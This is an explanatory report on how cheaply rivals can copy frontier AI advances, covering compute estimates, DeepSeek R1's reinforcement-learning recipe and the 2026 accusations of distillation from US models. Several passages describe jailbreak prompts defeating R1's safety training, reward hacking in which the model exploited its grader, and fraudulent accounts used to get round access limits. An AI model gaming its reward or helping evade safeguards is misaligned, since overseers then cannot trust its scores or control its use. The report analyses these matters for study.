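# Which Frontier AI Advances Are Cheap to Copy and Which Need Matching Compute

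## What a rival needs to copy an AI advance

The most capable general-purpose AI models come from a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their discoveries tend to reach rivals eventually, through papers, staff who change jobs, or the evidence of a product that works. Whether a rival can use the knowledge depends on the kind of advance. A poorer company can copy a method that needs little computing power, but it can't do much with one that mainly requires running an enormous cluster of chips for months.

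Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are the usual example of a training method that spread. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 without publishing how it was trained. Within months, several other developers had their own reasoning models, some trained with several times less compute (the processing used to train or run a model, measured in arithmetic operations, or FLOP, or in chip-hours), according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The best-known copy, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), was built on a model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek already had, and the added training cost about $294,000 in chip time.

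A rival that knows a model's full design still needs enough chips to train at the same scale. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. DeepSeek pretrained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 chips in just under two months, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). At that pace, the same cluster would need more than twenty years to complete a run the size of Grok 4's.

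In this report, the leader is the developer that first has an advance, the follower is the rival trying to reproduce it, and the compute gap is the ratio of their compute. A leader loses an advantage based on a secret once the secret gets out, but can keep one based on compute, private data or hardware even after full disclosure. Anyone worried about a few companies holding power over AI therefore needs to know which kind of advantage those companies have.

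### How a model is made

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a program combines with text to predict what comes next. The input and output text is made up of tokens, which are words or parts of words.

Pretraining comes first and usually takes the most compute. The developer feeds trillions of tokens of text, code and other data through the model and adjusts its parameters after each batch to improve its predictions. The result is a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any text but doesn't reliably answer questions or finish tasks. Post-training is everything done afterwards to turn the base model into a useful assistant, reasoner or agent. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and the training procedure adjusts it to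 make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference is running the finished model.

Pretraining took 2.664 million of V3's 2.788 million chip-hours, and post-training took only 5,000. Post-training has since become more elaborate. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company made separate specialist versions of its base model for mathematics, coding, agent work and other domains, training each with fine-tuning and then RL. It then trained a single model to match all the specialists.

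Raffel (2025), in *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, thinks that many frontier models come from semi-isolated teams that separately choose the architecture, clean the pretraining data, build the computing systems, and do the post-training. But Raffel doubts that the work divides so neatly. If it doesn't, a technique copied from one company's process may work less well in another's.

### Counting the compute of a training run

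A simple rule gives the compute of a training run to within a tolerable error. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about twice that, or 4 FLOP. Hence:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

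The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and Epoch AI's *Estimation* still uses it for a database of notable models. The rule leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another across a passage, which is minor for short passages and grows with their length.

Many current models need one adjustment. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so the rule should count only the active parameters, the ones a token actually uses. DeepSeek-V3 stores 671 billion parameters and activates 37 billion. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives:

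6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Putting in all 671 billion would overstate the answer eighteenfold.

The chip-hours can be used to check this compute estimate. Performing 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800 requires roughly 340 trillion operations per second per chip, about 35% of the H800's peak rate for 16-bit arithmetic. Large runs typically reach 30–50% of peak, according to Epoch AI, because chips spend time waiting for memory and the network. DeepSeek did part of its arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format, so the true share of peak was lower, but the two methods give similar estimates of total compute.

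The same calculation for the larger V4 model (49 billion active parameters, 33 trillion tokens) gives about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP before post-training. That is three times the figure for V3 but about a fiftieth of that for Grok 4. Yet DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning tests. Grok 4 may be a poor comparison, since Epoch AI suspects that it gained unusually little from its compute. Even so, total FLOP doesn't determine how good a model is, and a follower can make up some of the difference by other means.

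### Finding, reproducing and running

A model has at least three separate costs, though people quote "the cost" as if there were only one. A follower faces these costs in different proportions than the leader did.

Finding an advance is usually the expensive part. DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost $5.576 million, assuming chips rented at $2 per hour, but this excluded earlier research and trial experiments. Yang Zhilin, chief executive of Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, said that a reported $4.6 million for training Kimi K2 Thinking was not an official number. He said the cost was hard to quantify because so much of it was research and experiments, as Lv reported in *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* (2025). In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI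 spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs for released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other such work.

Reproducing a known advance ought to be much cheaper because the follower can skip the experiments that failed, but it is hard to say how much cheaper. If followers skipped most of the exploration, final runs should take up a larger share of their spending. Denain and Wu found a share of 22.6% at the Chinese developer MiniMax, which fits that expectation, and 12.3% at Z.ai, another Chinese developer, which hardly fits it. Their estimates cover only three companies and have wide error margins, so they can't settle the question, but both followers were evidently still paying for a lot of experiments.

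A rival that matches a model on benchmarks still needs the compute to run it at scale, which press accounts of cheap copies mostly ignore. Inference needs no backward pass, so each token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, compared with 6 in training. A model has therefore used as much compute in service as in pretraining once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was pretrained on. For DeepSeek-V3 that would be about 44 trillion tokens, which a popular service can exceed. OpenAI, which has around a billion users, split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and development and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). By the end of that year its fleet was equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips.

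### The ingredients of a copy

A rival may need six things to reproduce an advance: the idea, the practical know-how to make it work, data, training compute, suitable hardware, and a base model to start from. Few advances require large amounts of all six. Publication provides some of them in full and others not at all.

The idea is the easiest part to copy. A paper reveals all of it, and a product launch reveals much of it, because rivals learn that the thing can be done and set their researchers to work on it. An example from outside language models is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team built a rival, RoseTTAFold, knowing the broad design but not the detailed architecture or the training methods. By Epoch AI's reading of the published charts, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard accuracy measure,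 impressively close to AlphaFold 2's 90.2% but clearly below it.

Much of such a shortfall is know-how, as the *DeepSeek-V4* report illustrates. Other researchers had already published a method called Hyper-Connections, which widens the channel carrying information from one layer of a model to the next. DeepSeek found that training often became numerically unstable when it stacked many such layers. Its engineers fixed this by requiring the matrix that mixes the channel's contents to have no negative entries and to have rows and columns that each sum to one, which stops the mixing step from amplifying the signal. Although the idea was public, a large developer still had to work out how to use it in a large model. Because DeepSeek published the fix, the next developer can use it without having to rediscover it.

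Rivals can get some of the training data they need from public releases, but not all of it. When Moonshot published its very large Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it released the weights, a technical report, low-level chip code and a communication library (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, 2026). It kept the training datasets and described only how it had collected them, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. Withholding data in this way is common, but Nvidia has released large pretraining datasets. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that about 70% of its model's 12.5 trillion pretraining tokens came from Nvidia's collection. At least for general text and code, a rival no longer has to gather everything itself.

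A rival that copies a published design still needs its own training compute. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active, which makes it close in size to DeepSeek's V3. Its developers also used the Kimi team's published findings to choose the number of attention heads, the parts of the model that relate tokens to one another. They got this design advice for free, but not the chips. The model came out of a Korean government programme to build a "sovereign" AI, about twenty months after DeepSeek described V3.

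A rival needs suitable hardware as well as enough compute, because scattered or slowly connected chips can't always do the same job as well-connected ones, even with the same number of FLOP. This applies even to a rival that only wants to run a model someone else has trained. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends systems of 64 or more accelerators joined by fast links for running the model.

To pretrain a base model, a rival needs data, compute and hardware on the scale described above, unless it can download the weights of a finished one. DeepSeek built smaller reasoning models this way, starting from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Published weights probably help a poorly funded rival more than any paper does, but they don't help it train the next, larger base model, and the companies that release them could stop doing so.

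### Compute-equivalent gain

Comparing such different advances requires a common unit. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), which measures how many times more training compute the old method would need to match the new one.

Suppose a model trained the old way with 10^24 FLOP solves 60% of the problems on a test, and a new method raises this to 70% with the same compute. If the old method would have needed 5 × 10^24 FLOP to reach 70%, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 5.

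CEG measures how much an advance is worth, but not how much it costs to copy. Davidson and colleagues studied improvements that developers add after the initial training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. Most had a CEG above 5 and some above 20, while the fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1% of the original training. These 2023 figures come from other people's experiments, and each applies only to particular benchmarks, so a CEG of 20 in arithmetic does not mean the model improved as much as it would have from twenty times more training overall.

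The unit also shows why a good idea may not help a follower for long. Suppose a leader has ten times the follower's training compute. If only the follower has a method with a CEG of 5, its effective compute (raw compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it) rises fivefold, and the leader's advantage shrinks from tenfold to twofold. Once the leader adopts the method too, its advantage returns to tenfold. This calculation assumes that the CEG is the same for training runs of any size, but for some methods the gain grows with the size of the run.

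## Reasoning by reinforcement learning on an existing base model

OpenAI's reasoning models are the clearest case of an advance that rivals copied with little additional compute. Four months after OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well in competition mathematics. Training R1 from V3, DeepSeek's existing base model, took about 5% of the chip time already spent on V3.

### What OpenAI disclosed and what DeepSeek published

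OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that announced o1, consists mostly of test scores. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 9% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o.

According to the post, OpenAI used RL to improve the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Two charts show AIME accuracy rising steadily with the logarithm of compute, one for compute used in training and the other for compute used in answering. The post doesn't identify the algorithm, the base model or the training problems, and it gives no amounts of compute. OpenAI also showed users a summary instead of the raw chain of thought, for reasons that included "competitive advantage", user experience and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning.

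Rivals still learned that RL on written reasoning works and that more of it works better, which was the most valuable thing to know. They didn't learn how OpenAI graded the reasoning or whether it also used some kind of explicit search.

DeepSeek was much more open in January 2025, releasing the weights of two models, R1-Zero and R1, with a paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, on how it had trained them. A later version of the paper, revised for the journal *Nature*, added detailed settings and costs.

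For R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied RL directly to V3's base model, without first training it on examples of good reasoning. DeepSeek prompted the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. An automatic checker rewarded correct answers and correct use of the tags, but did not score the quality of the reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's first-attempt score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew much longer, and the count of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" rose five- to sevenfold.

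R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English, so DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages. It fine-tuned the model on thousands of readable examples, applied RL, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 samples, and finished with a round of RL that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, against 79.2% for o1. On the 2025 exam, which came out after DeepSeek had trained the model, R1 scored 75% and o1 scored 80%.

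R1 did not replicate o1's safety. In DeepSeek's own tests with "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to bypass a model's safety training, R1 gave unsafe answers 86% of the time and o1 12%. An external filter cut R1's figure to 4%, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter.

### How the algorithm works

The algorithm behind R1 is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). DeepSeek had published it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), seven months before o1 appeared, so it had a suitable algorithm before it had o1 to copy.

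Each training step starts with a batch of questions that have known answers. For every question the current model writes a group of answers, 16 in the case of R1. A checker then grades each one, for instance with 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Next, the program works out each answer's advantage, meaning how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

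Finally, the program adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training reinforces unnecessary steps in a correct solution as much as the steps that mattered.

Suppose the model writes four answers to a problem and only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct answer's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update therefore pushes the model more strongly towards the correct answer than away from each wrong one. If three of the four answers are correct instead, each correct answer gets +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73, since the rarer outcome always gets the stronger push.

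If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. If the model never solves a problem, more attempts don't help. When all the rewards are equal, the formula divides zero by zero, so practical versions add a tiny constant to the denominator, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes.

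The formula alone doesn't supply all the know-how for RL, such as how to set the two safeguards that keep updates from damaging the model. The first limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability. With a limit of 0.2, once a token in a correct answer has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further brings no further gain. The second is a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. In the first RL stage for R1, DeepSeek set the limit at 10, which is very loose. It found that low values stopped many tokens from contributing to learning, while high ones risked instability. It also replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

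GRPO is attractive because it uses less memory than the older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how much reward an answer will earn. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that this reduces the copies of the model in memory from three to two, but GRPO usually needs many more answers per question.

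GRPO alone achieved little at first. In DeepSeek's 2024 experiment, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek used a much larger base model, raised the limit on answer length from 1,024 tokens to 32,768 and later 65,536, and graded answers with fixed rules instead of a learned reward model. These changes probably mattered far more than the algorithm's equations.

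### What R1 cost

The widely cited $294,000 cost covers only the final runs that turned V3's base model into R1, calculated at $2 per chip-hour, the same rate as in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3, all training | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

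Training R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 chips, and training R1 took about 80 hours on the same chips. In each of its 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. That made about 5.3 million answers in all, at a cost of less than four cents each.

A developer without a base model would also have to pay to train a model like V3, bringing the cost of the final training runs to about $5.9 million. That total excludes salaries, the trial runs on a 30-billion-parameter model using older chips, and the approaches that DeepSeek tried and dropped. The $294,000 cost of matching o1 therefore applies only to a company that already has a model like V3 and knows the training method.

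*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) mentions that some people doubted V3's figures too. It also notes that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on better chips, eleven times as many as V3, and performed no better. But V3's reported chip-hours are consistent with its size and training data, and *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reached a similar result using general scaling formulas.

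Epoch AI estimates R1's total training compute, including its base model, at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and offers a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10^25 for o1. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that post-training added relatively little compute, so the tenfold difference mainly reflects the base models. It isn't evidence that DeepSeek's reinforcement learning was ten times as efficient as OpenAI's. The o1 figure is also uncertain because OpenAI has never described GPT-4o in enough detail for a firm estimate.

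MiniMax, another follower, spent an amount of the same order. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, reports that the RL stage for MiniMax-M1, a model with 456 billion parameters, took 512 H800s for three weeks and cost about $530,000. MiniMax also started from a large model it already had.

### Smaller open copies

After DeepSeek published its recipe, other groups could use it without training a base model, because Alibaba had already released the weights of its Qwen2.5 models. DeepSeek itself had run more than 10,000 steps of RL on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base and reached 47.0% on the 2024 AIME.

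*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started from the same base model and beat both that result and DeepSeek's scores of 91.6% on a 500-problem version of MATH and 55.0% on a set of graduate-level science questions. The team, from the Chinese developer StepFun and Tsinghua University, simplified the training method by using ordinary PPO instead of GRPO, rewarding only a correct final answer, and dropping the penalty for drifting from a reference model. It trained on about 129,000 problems, mostly from public collections, and released them with the code and weights.

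Hu and colleagues stress that they needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, which overstates their efficiency because each of their steps was much larger. Each used 64 answers to each of 128 questions, or 8,192 answers in total, while each of DeepSeek's used 512. Over roughly 1,200 steps, their model generated about 9.8 million answers, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek's did. Depending on how long the answers were, their run may have used more compute than DeepSeek's.

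*DAPO* (17 March 2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, reports 50% on the 2024 AIME, again starting from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base. The team criticized earlier work for withholding training details, and published four changes to the algorithm along with its code and data. Outsiders could therefore download a complete working system for this kind of training within two months of R1's release.

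These groups copied the method quickly, but they didn't get a model like R1. Their models scored around 50% on an exam where R1-Zero scored 77.9%. DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter run is the most useful comparison, because it used nearly the same settings as R1-Zero and ran for at least 10,000 steps, with the same number of answers per step. It still scored 31 points lower. The training problems may have differed somewhat, but the obvious explanation is the base model.

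### Why the copy was cheap

GRPO can learn only if the base model already solves some of the problems. V3's base model scored 15.6% on the AIME before the training, so it produced plenty of successes to learn from. If a model solves a problem 15% of the time, a group of 16 answers will contain at least one success 93% of the time. At a success rate of 1%, that falls to 15%, and at 0.1% to less than 2%. A developer can compensate with bigger groups. At a 1% success rate, a group of 64 would contain a success nearly half the time, but the developer would have to generate four times as many answers.

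DeepSeek's early attempts without this head start, using a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, produced no meaningful improvement on the AIME. The small models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek saw gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more.

A model's pretraining data evidently matters as well as its size. DeepSeek later applied the same kind of training to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, and the result scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version.

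In this experiment, RL improved Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, before OpenAI released o1, so reasoning leaked from o1 can't explain the gain. This helps address the suspicion that V3 might have picked up some reasoning from OpenAI's models before DeepSeek started the RL that produced R1. V3's pretraining data included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models, and the models older than o1 may still have helped V3.

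Grading also cost very little, because no human had to judge millions of answers. A mathematics grader can be a few lines of code that compare the final answer with a reference, and a coding grader runs the program on test cases. When the programming contest sites didn't publish their test cases, DeepSeek had an older model write test generators and kept the tests that correct submissions passed and incorrect ones failed.

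The low price therefore applies only to tasks with cheap and reliable graders. Hu and colleagues left out proofs and multiple-choice questions because their grader couldn't handle them well. For helpfulness, DeepSeek had to use a learned reward model, which it used only in the last 400 steps because the model being trained began to exploit the grader's flaws. In one such run, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. In software engineering, each test took too long for large-scale RL. R1 solved 49.2% of the tasks in a standard software benchmark, only modestly more than V3's 42.0%, while its programming contest rating was 2029, compared with V3's 1134. Training agents on long tasks of this sort requires far more than a list of answers and is much more expensive.

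OpenAI's success made the project less risky, but DeepSeek still had to experiment. It tried a reward model that graded each step of the reasoning, and found that steps were hard to define and check, and that the model could easily exploit the grading. It also tried a tree search like the one in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, but was hampered by the enormous number of ways a text can continue. DeepSeek's paper let followers avoid both approaches, which would have seemed reasonable to anyone who had read only OpenAI's post.

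### Does the training add ability?

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of RL teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before or only makes it more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally. A first-attempt score can't distinguish between the two.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. The number of attempts can change which model scores higher. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time, and RL raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average first-attempt score rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the base model will nearly always solve the first problem and will solve the second 92% of the time, while the trained model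 can solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues repeatedly found that RL-trained models did better on one attempt at mathematics, coding and image problems, but that base models overtook them as attempts increased. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. During one training run, the first-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts kept falling. The choice of algorithm made very little difference. All six that the team tried, including GRPO and PPO, left a gap of more than 40 points between the trained model's first-attempt score and the base model's score with 256 attempts.

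A model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would succeed within 256 tries about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 it got right. The same check on the AIME covered too few problems to show much. The coding results followed the same pattern and are better evidence, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

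The finding is convincing for the models the team tested, but those were small runs from early 2025 on base models of at most 32 billion parameters. The tasks were also single questions, not long jobs in which a model acts, sees the result and tries again. Yue and colleagues left open whether more RL would eventually make a model surpass its base. When they increased the group from 8 answers to 32, the trained model's pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still eventually outperformed it.

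*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, by contrast, that RL can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base. A curriculum is a planned order of training tasks, typically from easy to hard. GRPO learns nothing from a problem that the model fails on every attempt, but practice on easier, related problems may raise the success rate enough for learning to start. If so, the ceiling that Yue and colleagues found would depend partly on how developers choose training problems.

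DeepSeek's results don't establish whether RL adds reasoning abilities that the base model lacked. R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% is the most impressive gain in this literature, but it is a gain in first-attempt score, and much of it could come from problems that V3's base model would have solved within a few hundred attempts. DeepSeek itself concludes that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning and that RL unlocks it, which is closer to the sceptics' position than the excitement about R1 suggests.

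Even if RL only makes a model more reliable, that is very useful, because a model that finds the right answer once in 256 attempts is little help to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts per problem raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, so this method isn't a substitute for RL.

If RL mostly brings out existing ability, a follower with a weak base model will be limited by that model, however faithfully it copies the recipe. If RL can add ability, the follower may be able to exceed that limit, but it will need many more attempts, larger groups and longer training to find the rare successes, so copying will no longer be cheap. DeepSeek warned that small models relying on large-scale RL would need enormous computing power and might still do worse than models trained on a stronger model's answers. In its own test, a 32-billion-parameter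 Qwen model reached 47.0% on the AIME through RL, but 72.6% when DeepSeek fine-tuned it on R1's output instead.

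## Training on a rival's outputs

DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did much better on the AIME after fine-tuning on R1's output because that output contained solutions the smaller model could rarely find on its own. This is distillation, in which developers train a weaker model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). A follower doesn't need to know how the leader built the teacher, as long as it can send the teacher questions. During 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused several Chinese developers of distilling American models on a huge scale. Chinese researchers describe the technique openly in their papers, but it is harder to determine how much of China's progress it explains.

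### From prompts to a trained student

The follower starts by choosing prompts that cover the skills it wants. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that fine-tuning sets have typically held around a million prompts and that finding good prompts is now often the hardest part.

Next, the follower sends the prompts to the teacher, usually through an API (the paid interface that lets a program query a model), and stores the replies. Written-out reasoning is more useful than a bare answer because the student can imitate every intermediate step. Google at first showed users Gemini's reasoning and then hid it. Lambert suggests in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026) that this was probably for fear of distillation. Followers have looked for other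 ways to get a model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek asked Anthropic's model Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Claude may not have reached the answer that way, but sound steps are still useful for training.

The follower then filters the replies. In mathematics and coding, it can discard wrong solutions with the same automatic checkers that RL uses. In other fields, it can have a model score the replies. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models. Reuters found their 2025 paper while reviewing more than 300 Chinese documents, and AsiaOne published the findings as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

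Finally, the student trains to predict the teacher's text one token at a time, as in pretraining. It learns the teacher's phrasing along with its methods, which Lambert says is why some Chinese models call themselves Claude.

Distilling R1 takes very little compute. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on them once takes 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9), or about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a four-thousandth of the compute for V3's pretraining. Generating the text with R1 takes another 3 × 10^20 FLOP, not counting answers that the filter removes.

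### Text, probabilities and grades

The term "distillation" comes from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, where it meant, more narrowly, training a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible output. Suppose the teacher is a language model that gives "therefore" a 60% chance of coming next, "so" 30% and "hence" 10%. Its written output contains only one of these words, but a student trained on the probabilities learns all three figures at once.

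Let p(v) be the teacher's probability for each token v, q(v) the student's, and x the token that the teacher actually wrote. Training tries to reduce one of these two quantities:

loss from text = −log q(x)

loss from probabilities = −Σ p(v) log q(v), summed over all tokens v

The teacher writes each token v with probability p(v), so the first loss equals the second when averaged over many unfiltered samples. Training on text therefore gives the follower the same signal with more noise, and it needs more data as a result. Lambert points out that a rival can't use the second method through an API, because the API doesn't return enough of the probabilities. A developer can use it with its own models or with any model whose weights it can download.

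A follower can also have the teacher grade the student's answers against a list of criteria during RL. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude this way. Lambert doubts that it helped much, because model-written grades are messy and the strongest models are too expensive to use on that scale. R1-Zero's training run supports his doubt, since it needed about 5.3 million grades, 35 times the roughly 150,000 exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek for all purposes. DeepSeek may have used Claude's grades in a small experiment or to train its own grader, but not to run RL on the scale of R1-Zero.

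### What the student gains

DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models of several sizes, and Epoch AI compares the scores. GPQA is a test of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
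| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept most of R1's ability on all three tests. It doesn't save much compute per token, since R1 activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, but it needs far less memory. As the students get smaller, their scores stay fairly high on MATH but drop sharply on the harder tests. GPQA questions have four options, so the smallest student's 33.8% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

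Epoch AI also estimated how much pretraining compute a model would need to reach the same scores without distillation. By that estimate, distillation reduced the compute needed several-fold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. The large gap between the two tests suggests that a follower can gain a narrow skill with very little compute, but that neither figure describes the model as a whole.

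The evidence on broader ability is thin. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on the savings from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models it distilled them from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But the small versions are noticeably worse at recalling facts. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a follower's compute go several times further across a broad range of abilities, which narrows a tenfold compute gap but probably doesn't close it.

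Unlike most methods, training on a rival's outputs favours the follower. A leader can adopt a rival's better algorithm and restore its full advantage, but it can't gain much by imitating a weaker model. It can still distil its own larger or unreleased models. Lambert credits much of the success of one version of Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, to distillation from the larger Opus.

### The accusations of 2026

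OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting hidden reasoning from its models around the time of R1's release. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to harvest outputs, according to Just Security.

In a much more detailed accusation published the same month, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million and Moonshot for 3.4 million, mostly aimed at coding, tool use and agent work. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

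Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax while the company was still collecting data. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If these records are accurate, they are good evidence that the companies were collecting training data, but not of how much better the resulting models became.

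Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argued that independent developers distil because they lack good data, while developers inside large technology companies can use data from other parts of the business. It noted that Anthropic hadn't yet accused any of the second group. In June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks to operators linked to Alibaba, more than its combined total for the other three companies it had accused, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by SCSP, a Washington think tank. Alibaba has plenty of business data, so a shortage of data can't be the whole motive.

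In September, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused the four companies that Anthropic had named, plus StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of all six companies' development strategy. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because it left out the cost of acquiring data by distillation.

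The agencies' list of models that DeepSeek distilled for V3 and R1 does not fit that last charge well. It includes GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released well after R1 came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but then most of the list is irrelevant to the original training cost. The list also omits o1, the model that R1 was famous for matching. It does include GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are old enough that DeepSeek could have used them.

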